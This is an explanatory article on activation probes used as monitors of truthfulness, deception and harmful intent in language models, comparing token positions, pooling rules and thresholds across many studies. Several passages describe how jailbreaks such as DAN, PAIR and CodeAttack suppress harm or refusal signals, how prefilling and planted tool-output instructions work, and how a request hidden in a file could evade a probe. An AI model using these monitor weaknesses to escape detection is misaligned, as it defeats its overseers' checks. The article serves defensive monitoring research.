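# Choosing token positions and pooling for probes of truthfulness, deception and harmful intent

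## What a probe reads and why pooling is needed

An activation probe is a small classifier that works on a language model's internal state instead of its text. Researchers train probes to detect false statements, deceptive answers or requests for help with an attack. Their main appeal is that they add little computation, because the model already computes its internal state in order to answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes need six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors that are medium-sized language models. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

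Truthfulness, deception and harmful intent are properties of a whole statement, answer or conversation. But a model has a separate internal state for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and a long answer has thousands of tokens. Anyone building a probe therefore has to choose which tokens to read and how to combine the readings into one result.

### Activations and scores

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, and the updated vector is that token's activation at that layer. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026), an activation typically contains several thousand numbers, and models range from 30 layers or fewer to 80 or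 more. Many probes use a single layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, after comparing layers by cross-validation on their training data. With a single layer, a 500-token answer gives the probe 500 activations.

The simplest probe is linear. It consists of a vector of weights w, as long as an activation, and a single number b, the bias. For token t with activation h_t it computes

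s_t = w · h_t + b

The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds b to get the per-token score. A higher score counts as more evidence of the property. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it the activation lies. A sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then maps the score to the range from 0 to 1, with a score of 0 becoming 0.5. It is safer to treat the output as the same score on another scale than as a probability, because McKenzie and colleagues found their probes imperfectly calibrated.

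The builder usually finds w and b by logistic regression, in which an optimiser adjusts them until the outputs match the labels of a set of examples. The language model stays fixed. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also test a method without optimisation. They subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and use the result as w.

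### Why later tokens carry more

Each layer contains an attention step, which mixes information between tokens. In models that generate text, this step is causal, meaning that a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two texts that begin alike therefore have the same activations until they diverge. For example, "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales" is true and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but their activations are identical up to and including "of". A probe that reads only those tokens cannot tell the sentences apart, however well it is trained. The model also doesn't revise the activations of early tokens when later ones arrive. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) gives garden-path sentences, in which a late word overturns the natural reading of the earlier ones, as a case where this restriction can cause the model itself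 to make mistakes.

The last token, by contrast, is the only position that attends to every other, which is why *Follow the Features* (2026) uses it in its method for selecting training examples by their activations. But the last token's activation may not retain everything in the text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the context inside a single activation as compressed and filtered, and argues that combining many positions recovers signal that no single position keeps. Both arguments are based on how the architecture works, and neither shows how much information about a particular property, such as deception, is still present at the last token in a particular model.

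### One label, many tokens

Most labels apply to a whole response. A person or a grading model marks an answer as deceptive without indicating which tokens made it so. Each training example therefore has a single label but one activation vector per token, and the number of tokens varies from text to text. These vectors have to be reduced to one number before they can be compared with the label.

The builder first sets a token mask, the set of positions that the probe may read. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's training examples for deception the mask covers 7 of 56 tokens, partly because the system prompt says outright whether the assistant is honest or deceptive, and a probe with access to it would only have to spot the word. Over the T tokens that remain, there are four basic choices:

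- Last token: use s_T, the score at the final position of the masked text, and ignore the others.
- Mean: use the average, (s_1 + … + s_T)/T.
- Max: use the highest of s_1, …, s_T.
- No pooling: keep all T scores, to display them over the text or to act on each one as it arrives.

Pooling is any rule that turns the activations or scores of many tokens into one vector or one score. Using token scores without an explicit pooling rule can still amount to pooling. For example, a monitor that stops an answer at the first token scoring above a threshold flags exactly the answers whose highest score exceeds that threshold, which is max pooling applied as the answer is generated.

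Some pooling methods average over short windows before taking the maximum, and others learn from the data how much weight to give each token. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of pooling methods, defines 19 strategies, including averages over named entities only, over subject-verb-object triples, and over the last fragment of each word. Hazenoot and colleagues looked for environmental, social and governance themes in financial sentences and found no single best rule even within that one dataset. The last token did best on environmental themes, and max pooling did best on the other two.

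Fitting the direction w and using it to score a text are separate steps, and a probe can perform worse when they use different tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions on last-token activations, then applied them to every token and kept the maximum score. Ranking quality fell in all six cases, by as much as 0.10 on truthfulness, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activations in the middle of a text can have a different average and spread from those at the end, so a direction that separates the classes at the end may not separate them elsewhere. The experiment did not include directions fitted on all tokens, so it is evidence against fitting and scoring on different tokens, but it does not show how well max pooling would work with a probe trained for it.

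### Averaging before or after scoring

Mean pooling comes in two versions. Hazenoot and colleagues average the activations into one vector and give that vector to the probe. Bajwa and Poesio score every token and average the scores. For a linear probe the two give the same number:

(1/T) Σ (w · h_t + b) = w · ((1/T) Σ h_t) + b

The weights and the bias are the same for every token, so they come out of the sum. Rescaling each dimension of the activations by constants from the training set, as Bajwa and Poesio do, preserves the identity because it is also linear. A builder can therefore store and train on one averaged vector per text instead of thousands, and still break any text's score down by token to see which words raised it.

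It fails when a nonlinear step comes before the averaging. Suppose one text has two tokens with scores 8 and −4, and another has two tokens that both score 1. The mean scores are 2 and 1, so the first text ranks higher, and applying a sigmoid after averaging keeps that order (0.88 against 0.73). Applying the sigmoid to each token before averaging gives 0.51 and 0.73. This reverses the order because the sigmoid flattens extreme scores, so the 8 counts for barely more than a 4 would.

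The result of max pooling also depends on whether the maximum is taken before or after scoring. McKenzie and colleagues score each token and take the highest score. Hazenoot and colleagues and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) first take the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens, then score the resulting vector. If two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the probe weights are (1, −1), the token scores are 1 and −1, so the first method gives 1. The second method produces the vector (1, 1), which matches neither token and scores 0. Papers call both methods "max pooling", but results for one do not automatically carry over to the other.

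Kramár and colleagues test probes that pass each activation through a small neural network before averaging. The average of the network's outputs generally differs from its output on the average activation, so a builder who trains one version and deploys the other is using a different probe from the one they trained.

### A ten-token example

Suppose a monitor is given two ten-token responses and flags any response with a pooled score above 0. Response A is harmful, and its token scores are −2, −2, −1, −2, 4, 3, −1, −2, −2, −1. The two high scores are a real signal of harm. Response B is harmless. Nine of its tokens score −2, and one stray token in the middle scores 3.

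| Pooling rule | A (harmful) | Verdict on A | B (harmless) | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | missed | −2 | correct |
| Mean | −0.6 | missed | −1.5 | correct |
| Max | 4 | caught | 3 | false alarm |
| Best rolling mean, width 3 | 2 | caught | −0.33 | correct |

The last-token score of A is an assumption of this example. In a real model, attention might have carried the signal forward and raised that score above 0. The mean misses A because the eight tokens without the signal outweigh the two that have it. Max pooling keeps the signal in A at full strength, but it also keeps the stray token in B at full strength. The rolling mean averages each run of three neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, so it still detects two adjacent high scores but not an isolated one.

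Only the rolling mean classifies both responses correctly, but the numbers were chosen to show the mechanism, and with other numbers another rule would do better. If A's signal were a single token scoring 4 with a −2 on either side, its highest rolling mean would be 0 and the monitor would miss it.

### Judging a monitor

At a given threshold, a monitor's false positive rate is the share of negative examples it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of positive examples it misses. As the threshold rises, the false positive rate falls or stays the same, while the false negative rate rises or stays the same.

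Most papers summarise a probe with a measure that needs no threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it with ties counted as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it allows a fair comparison between probes whose scores lie on different scales. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy for that reason. In the ten-token example, all four rules score A above B, so each has an AUROC of 1 on that pair, including the three that gave a wrong verdict. A threshold of −1 would have corrected the mean's verdict, and one of 3.5 would have corrected the maximum's. But AUROC doesn't measure whether a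 builder can find such a threshold in advance, or whether it will hold for responses of other lengths. Adding 90 more tokens at −2 to response A lowers its mean to −1.86, below B's, so no threshold on the mean can then flag A without also flagging B.

The false positive rate matters most where nearly all traffic is harmless. If a hypothetical service has a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, a monitor that catches 43% of the harmful ones at a 1% false positive rate raises 43 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 230 is correct. Halving the false positive rate would remove about 5,000 false alarms, while catching every harmful conversation would add only 57 correct ones. McKenzie and colleagues measured the 43% for their best probe on high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, although the average AUROC of their probes was above 0.91. The best language-model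 monitor in their comparison reached 55%. AUROC looks so much better because it averages over every threshold, including many that would flag a large part of all harmless traffic.

Gao reports a starker case, in which a probe on the averaged activations of a tool-using agent had to predict whether the agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. An operator could not have foreseen this failure from the AUROC, although part of the gap arises because the AUROC ranks single attempts while the false-alarm limit applies to tasks with ten attempts each. The 38 positive cases also fell just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set.

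Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold using an error measure that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks get less than half the weight of a miss, because the team accepts an occasional false alarm there. How low the false positive rate has to be depends on what an alarm triggers. McKenzie and colleagues consider their probes unfit to act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. But they think the same probes could be useful at false positive rates of 20 to 40% as a first filter that only passes conversations on to a more expensive monitor.

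## Deciding when the verdict is needed and which tokens count

The action an alarm triggers also determines when the verdict is needed. A filter that blocks harmful requests needs it before the reply begins, a monitor that cuts off harmful answers needs it while the model is writing, and an audit that passes conversations to a human reviewer can wait until the conversation ends. Timing determines which tokens exist when the probe runs, so it should be decided before pooling rules are compared.

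### Before, during or after the reply

Before generation, the probe can read only the prompt. It can use the last token of the request, the last token of the whole prompt, or a mean or maximum over the prompt. This suits harmful intent, which the request often expresses, but is less suitable for truthfulness and deception, because the model has not yet made the statement being judged and the probe can only forecast it.

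During generation, the probe can also read the reply so far, but not the rest of it. This rules out the last token of the finished reply, the mean over the whole reply, and any learned weighting that needs all the tokens first. The probe can still use a running maximum or a running mean. A running maximum never falls, so an alarm based on it never has to be withdrawn. A running mean can cross the threshold and fall back. With token scores of 6, −2, −2 and −2, the running mean goes from 6 to 2, 0.67 and 0, so a monitor with a threshold of 1 raises an alarm at the first token even though the mean over the finished reply is below the threshold.

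A builder can also probe a fixed number of tokens at the start of the reply. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) does this to defend against prefilling, in which an attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. The probe averages the activations of the first few generated tokens, and the system replaces the reply with a refusal if the probe's output exceeds 0.5. Together with a second probe, which reads the prompt and steers the model towards refusal, it cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 68% to 8% on a Mistral model and from 53% to 0% on a Llama model. The paper presents the method as a defence against standard prefilling templates, so these figures are weak evidence that it detects harm in general. The probe also cannot detect anything that appears after the tokens it reads.

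After generation, a probe can use any token position and pooling rule, and an auditor can run the transcript through a different model. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed finished transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed the second model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It found 56.8% of the positive transcripts at a threshold set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold set for 1%. This method can be used when the agent's own activations are unavailable, but the score reflects how the second model processes the text, not the internal state of the agent that wrote it.

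Waiting for the reply can help a probe only through the tokens the reply adds, because later tokens leave the prompt's activations unchanged.

### What to put in the token mask

A masked-out token still influences the probe, because attention has already carried information from it into later tokens. For example, a probe that excludes the system prompt's tokens can still pick up the prompt's effect on the tokens that follow.

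Including the system prompt makes sense when the operator's instructions are under suspicion. Otherwise it adds little, because a service usually sends the same system prompt with every conversation. If the prompt differs between positive and negative training examples, the probe may learn that difference instead of the intended one. The builder may not notice the prompt, because some software adds it automatically. According to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Dream-7B's tokenizer inserts a default system message, while LLaDA-8B's does not. The template for SmolLM3 in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) adds the current date, the knowledge cutoff and the reasoning mode. If a team ran its harmful examples in March and its harmless ones in April, a probe that reads those tokens could separate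 them by date.

Chat-template tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. They are the same in every conversation, so differences between their activations come entirely from the surrounding text. This makes the last template token before the reply a convenient place for a probe. But because the model is about to reply at that point, the probe may detect the coming refusal instead of the harm in the request. Template tokens also dilute the signal when they are included in an average over a short request.

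The user's request is the natural place to look for harmful intent, but the main risk is that the probe learns vocabulary instead of intent. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes on four models at their default threshold. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples in which most of the probes it compared flagged discussions of game strategy. Masking tokens can't fix this, because the misleading words are part of the request.

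Quoted and tool-supplied text can cause the same error in a stronger form. A moderator may paste in a threat and ask which rule it breaks, or an agent may open a web page that contains instructions for making a weapon. Tokens in that passage are likely to score high whoever wrote them, and under max pooling one of them is enough to flag the conversation. Leaving tool outputs out of the mask avoids the false alarm, but a user could then evade the probe by putting a harmful request in a file and writing only "follow the attached instructions". It would also prevent a probe such as the one Gao tested from detecting instructions planted in tool outputs. Giving tool text its own score and threshold is safer. Text that a user pastes into a message is often unmarked, so the training data needs harmless requests that contain harmful quotations.

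Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. One reason to include these tokens is that the reasoning may contain a plan that the answer leaves out. But a model may also describe a harm in detail in its reasoning before refusing, and long reasoning outweighs a short answer in a mean over both. The token mask also needs a rule for when reasoning is switched off. In that case, Qwen3-8B's template inserts an empty thinking block, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) counts the response as starting after that block. "The last template token before the reply" can therefore be a different token depending on whether reasoning is on.

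A verdict on truthfulness or deception depends on the final answer, because that is what the user receives and usually what the label describes. The tokens that state the exact answer may carry more of the signal than the words around them. For harmful intent, the answer can be misleading, because refusals use stock phrases and often repeat the request. If the training set pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, a probe can separate the classes by detecting apologies rather than harmful intent.

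The end-of-sequence token attends to the whole text, but only a finished reply has one. If the reply stops at a length limit, the last token is an arbitrary word in mid-sentence. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that repetition or topic drift late in the reply often degrades activations at the final position, so it uses activations from the end of the first sentence instead. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) removes the end marker and a final full stop before running the model, so the last token is the number, name or letter given as the answer.

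### Harmful intent: the request or the refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token before the reply in Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-instruct-8B and Qwen2-instruct-7B. The whole request is available at both positions, so both could in principle carry the same information.

The team first removed the template tokens that follow the instruction, so that the models had to start their replies directly after the last instruction token. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama2, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama3 and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2. The template tokens contribute to refusal, but the models still refused most harmful requests without them.

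Harm and refusal are hard to tell apart in ordinary data, because a model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. The team used the exceptions: harmful requests that the model accepted, and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. At each position and layer they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests into one centre and those of accepted harmless requests into another. They then compared the activation h of each exception with both centres:

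s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

A positive s means the exception is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last instruction token, accepted harmful requests mostly had a positive average s and refused harmless requests a negative one, so requests were grouped by whether they were harmful. At the last template token, the signs reversed and requests were grouped by whether the model refused them. The table shows an idealised version of this pattern.

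| Request | Model's reply | Score at last instruction token | Score at last template token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | High | High |
| Harmful | Complies | High | Low |
| Harmless | Refuses | Low | High |
| Harmless | Complies | Low | Low |

A typical training set contains only the first and last rows, where the two positions look equally good. A probe at the template token can therefore pass its tests while measuring whether the model will refuse. In use, it would give low scores to harmful requests that the model is about to fulfil, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. It would also flag harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake.

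The reversal has a possible confound, because some of the distance between accepted and refused requests may come from differences between datasets. The models refused almost everything in the two main harmful datasets under the normal template, so the team added a third, Sorry-Bench, to find enough accepted requests. A steering experiment, which added a direction to the activations while the model ran, doesn't depend on that comparison. The team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the instruction-token direction to harmless requests moved answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the template-token direction mostly left them at "No". The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The treatments were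 not quite equal, because the team applied the template-token direction to more tokens after finding that it had little effect on the instruction alone.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarly low cosine, 0.16, on GPT-OSS, a newer open model from OpenAI. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for common refusal phrases, but *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found this method less reliable for reasoning models. Repeating the experiment on a reasoning model therefore requires a different way to count refusals.

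The team also built a detector, Latent Guard, from the instruction token, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It caught 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama2 had accepted, 59.3% for Llama3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained for moderation, caught 45.5%, 37.3% and 59.4% respectively. Latent Guard did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, where the Llama2 version wrongly flagged about 65% of safe messages and the other two caught only about a third of unsafe ones. The team did not compare Latent Guard with a version built at the template token, so these figures don't measure how much choosing the wrong position hurts detection.

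A probe at the right position can also fail if it reads the wrong layer or if the attack changes the harm signal itself. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 and separate in layers 20 to 28. They also examined three successful jailbreaks in a late layer. DAN, which gives the model a persona, left the harm signal in place and suppressed refusal. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harm signal and raised the refusal signal, but the model still complied. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both. A probe at the instruction token would probably miss PAIR and CodeAttack, and one at the template token would probably miss DAN and CodeAttack.

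The harm signal returned while the model was writing the reply. DAN and PAIR then resembled ordinary harmful answers, and CodeAttack's signal was weaker but still distinct from that of harmless text. This is the best argument here for monitoring the reply as well as the prompt. But Chua and colleagues measured each type of attack at the reply token where its signal peaked, and someone running a monitor would not know that token in advance.

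Even a probe that ignores refusal may respond to the topic instead of the harm. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five models with a mask that excluded template tokens. The probes' AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data, but 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 pairs of requests. Each pair had one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. At the original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones.

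Training a probe on the last user token with such pairs raised AUROC on held-out pairs to at least 0.980 for the three models tested. The distinction was therefore available at that position, but the probe had not learned it from the broad training data. However, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.955 after the same training, so much of the improvement may come from differences in wording.

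### Five ways to select response tokens

For truthfulness, the choice is usually among the response tokens. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used HaluProbe, their detector of false or unsupported statements, to compare five schemes. The table gives its accuracy on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, then on the HaluEval benchmark.

| Scheme | How it reaches a verdict | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
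|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Combines all tokens' features, then classifies once | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.51 |
| First token | Classifies the first token only | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.52 |
| Last token | Classifies the last token only | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Per token | Flags the response if it flags any token | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Windows of 2, moving by 1 | Flags the response if it flags any window | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
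| Windows of 4, moving by 2 | Same | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.89 |
| Windows of 8, moving by 4 | Same | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.83 |

An accuracy of 0.5 is roughly chance, so only the per-token and window schemes worked. Both can run during generation because neither needs the finished response. Wang and colleagues attribute the success of windows to their uniform size and the weaker per-token result to noisy labels.

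The gap probably overstates how much token selection matters. HaluProbe's classifier received attention patterns and output probabilities as well as activations, so the comparison did not test activation probes alone. The model that labelled the responses also had to list the exact phrases that were wrong. If those phrases were used to label tokens and windows, the token and window schemes had more precise training data than the others. The near-chance result for the last token also conflicts with *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025), which found the last token the best of three fixed positions on two question-answering datasets, on average only 2% behind a method that learns which tokens to use. HaluProbe's result is a good reason to test short windows, but not to rule out the last token.

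### What to write down before training

A written specification prevents the mask from changing unnoticed between training and use. These entries describe a hypothetical filter that blocks harmful requests:

- Property: the request asks for help that would enable harm, whether or not the model refuses it.
- Timing: before the first token of the reply.
- Model and template: the exact versions, the default system message, and whether reasoning is on.
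- Mask: the user's message only, without the system prompt or template tokens. Tool outputs get a separate score.
- Position and pooling: the last token of the user's message, in training and in use.
- Length: the maximum number of tokens, and which end of a longer message the filter drops. A last-token probe has to keep the end.
- Test cases: harmful requests that the model accepts, harmless ones that it refuses, legitimate requests on dangerous topics, and messages that quote harmful text. Each group gets its own error rate.

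## Reading a single token: the end of the prompt, the answer or the last token

The harmful-request filter specified above reads a single token. This takes the least storage and computation, because each text has only one activation to store and nothing to average. Choosing the token is the hard part. For truthfulness, the main candidates are the last token of the prompt, a token inside the answer and the last token of the reply. Question answering is a good task for comparing them, because checking a reply against a reference answer usually shows whether it is right.

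### When one position is enough

Probing one position can be enough because attention has already moved information from earlier tokens into it. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the activation at "Hartford" can combine information about the state in the question, the property asked for (its capital) and the name "Hartford" itself.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested how much a probe depends on this transfer, using 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. They first trained probes to detect wrong answers. Then they ran the models again and, for a probe at layer k, blocked every later token from attending to the key question tokens in layers 1 to k. In a question about the capital of South Carolina, these tokens include "South Carolina" and "capital". Some of the probe's predictions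 reversed, while others hardly changed. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had little effect.

The team sorted examples into two groups by whether the prediction reversed, so the groups differ partly by construction. Two further tests give better evidence. When the team replaced the subject of the question with one from another question, predictions reversed much more often in the group whose predictions depended on the question. When the team ran the model on the answer alone, predictions in the other group stayed nearly the same.

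In the group where the probe depended on the question, the model was also right more often, and the people and things asked about were better known, than in the group where the probe depended on the answer alone. On obscure facts, then, a probe may be scoring the answer by itself and not whether it fits the question. A builder can check for this by pairing answers with the wrong questions. If the scores stay the same, the probe is not comparing the answer with the question.

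Reading a single token is not enough if the error comes after it. It can also fail if the information no longer helps the model predict the next token, which is what training rewards. Once the reply has moved on to why Hartford is iconic, the next word may not depend on whether Hartford was the right answer. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the signal is still present at the end of the reply.

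### Exact answer tokens

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) measured this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They noted that earlier probes usually read the last token of the reply or of the prompt, and proposed a third position, the exact answer tokens. These are the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring whatever follows. In the example above, changing "Hartford" to "Boston" makes the answer wrong, while changing "iconic" to "historic" does not.

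The experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and pronoun resolution. The models wrote replies of unrestricted length, and the team located the answer in each one as follows:

1. If the task has a fixed set of possible answers, simple text rules find the one given.
2. For an open question, a program searches the reply for the reference answer.
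3. If the reference answer is not there, Mistral-7B-Instruct receives the question, the reply and some worked examples, and copies out the short answer. A program checks that the copied text occurs in the reply, and the team allows up to five attempts.
4. If no attempt succeeds, the team drops the question, so that a missing answer cannot give away the label.

They then trained logistic-regression probes on the first and last exact answer tokens and on the tokens just before and after them. The probe on the last exact answer token did better than the one on the first, and about as well as the one on the token just after it.

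This procedure uses the reference answer to locate correct answers to open questions, but a language model to locate most of the wrong ones. If the language model tends to draw the boundaries differently, such as by including a title or a closing quotation mark, a probe could learn that difference. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4o extract the answer from every reply, right or wrong. Their manual check found it 96.6% accurate on exact answer tokens. With these positions, ordinary linear probes on Llama-3-8B reached AUROCs from 0.70 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, to 0.89 on PopQA, which emphasises lesser-known subjects. The exact answer position can therefore be used without reference answers, although these figures don't show how much better it is than other positions.

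Orgad and colleagues also trained probes at many layers and tokens to see how the signal changed through the reply. It was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model began to write, peaked at the exact answer and rose again towards the end, though not as high. This pattern held for nearly all models and datasets, and the best layers were usually in the middle or later part of the network. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), pronoun resolution (Winobias) and arithmetic problems (Math).

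| Position | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: Math | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Winobias | Llama: Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-last token of reply | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

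The exact answer token is best in every column, but its lead over the last token ranges from 0.02 to 0.18. The gap varies more among the base models. On Winobias, Llama-3-8B scored 0.59 at the last token and 0.91 at the exact answer. On questions about film casts, the same model scored 0.82 at the last token and 0.80 at the exact answer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Mistral base model scored highest at the end of the question, with 0.88 against 0.84 at the exact answer. This variation may explain why HaluProbe and the work on adaptive token selection reached such different conclusions about the last token.

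Finding the exact answer also improves a much simpler detector, which uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens. For the Mistral base model on TriviaQA, a detector using the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens scored 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the probe. For a builder who has already located the answer, this detector is worth trying before training anything.

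### The end of the first sentence

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* objects that locating exact answers requires the reference answer and often a second model. The reference answer isn't always needed, since GPT-4o located exact answers without one in the work by Luo and colleagues. But needing a second model is a real drawback. The paper avoids it by reading the end of the first sentence, relying on the fact that models often answer there and then keep writing.

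The paper gives examples of what can follow an answer. When asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with "No", explained that both were American and ended with "So the answer is yes". When asked when a novelist was born, it gave a date and then began to describe her books. When asked where a radio station was located, it repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit.

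A program finds the end of the first sentence by scanning for the first full stop that is not part of a decimal number, an abbreviation, an ellipsis or a person's initials. The table compares AUROC at the final token and at the end of the first sentence. The probes were small neural networks, and the paper's selection rule determined the layer.

| Dataset | Llama: final token | Llama: first sentence | Mistral: final token | Mistral: first sentence |
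|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SQuAD | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Llama gained 0.15 on average and Mistral less than 0.02. The paper attributes this to Mistral-7B-Instruct usually stopping soon after its first sentence, while Llama often continued to the 30-token limit. Many of Llama's final tokens were therefore arbitrary words in the middle of a sentence. Much of the gain comes from fixing a problem that the short limit made worse, so the gain should be smaller when replies are allowed to finish.

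The prompts also included an instruction to answer as briefly as possible, which helps a rule that relies on the answer coming at the start. The rule would fail on replies that begin with reasoning. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, had their models solve arithmetic problems step by step and finish with the words "Final answer:" and a number. The first sentence of such a reply ends long before the answer, but a text search for the fixed phrase finds the answer's exact position. When a builder controls the prompt, asking for a fixed answer format is often the simplest way to get exact answer tokens.

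The first sentence of the Derrickson reply is "No", but the reply concludes "yes". If the user receives the whole reply, a probe at the end of the first sentence has scored an answer that the reply later reverses. The system should either cut the reply where the probe reads it or label the first sentence's answer separately from the final one. The scanner also has to distinguish "No." as a complete sentence, as in this reply, from the abbreviation in "No. 3".

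### Forecasting an error or checking an answer

A probe at the end of the prompt can only predict whether the model is likely to err, for example because the subject is obscure. If the model samples two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, the probe gives both the same score.

AUROC can hide this limitation. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A probe at the end of the prompt separates the two kinds of question perfectly and knows nothing else. If the model gives one sampled answer per question, a randomly chosen wrong answer belongs to a hard question with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and a randomly chosen correct answer belongs to an easy question with probability 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. Counting ties as half,

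AUROC = 0.875 × 0.75 + ½ (0.875 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.75) ≈ 0.81

Among several answers to the same question, the probe detects errors no better than chance (its AUROC is exactly 0.5), even though its overall AUROC of 0.81 is fairly good.

Most published comparisons would miss this, because they generate one answer per question and always take the most probable next token. The prompt then determines the answer, so the probe never has to account for random variation from sampling. In one experiment, Orgad and colleagues instead sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe at the exact answer token rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three tasks tested, with gains of 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model had shown no preference for the correct answer. A probe at the end of the prompt would have given all 30 answers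 the same score, so it could not have chosen among them.

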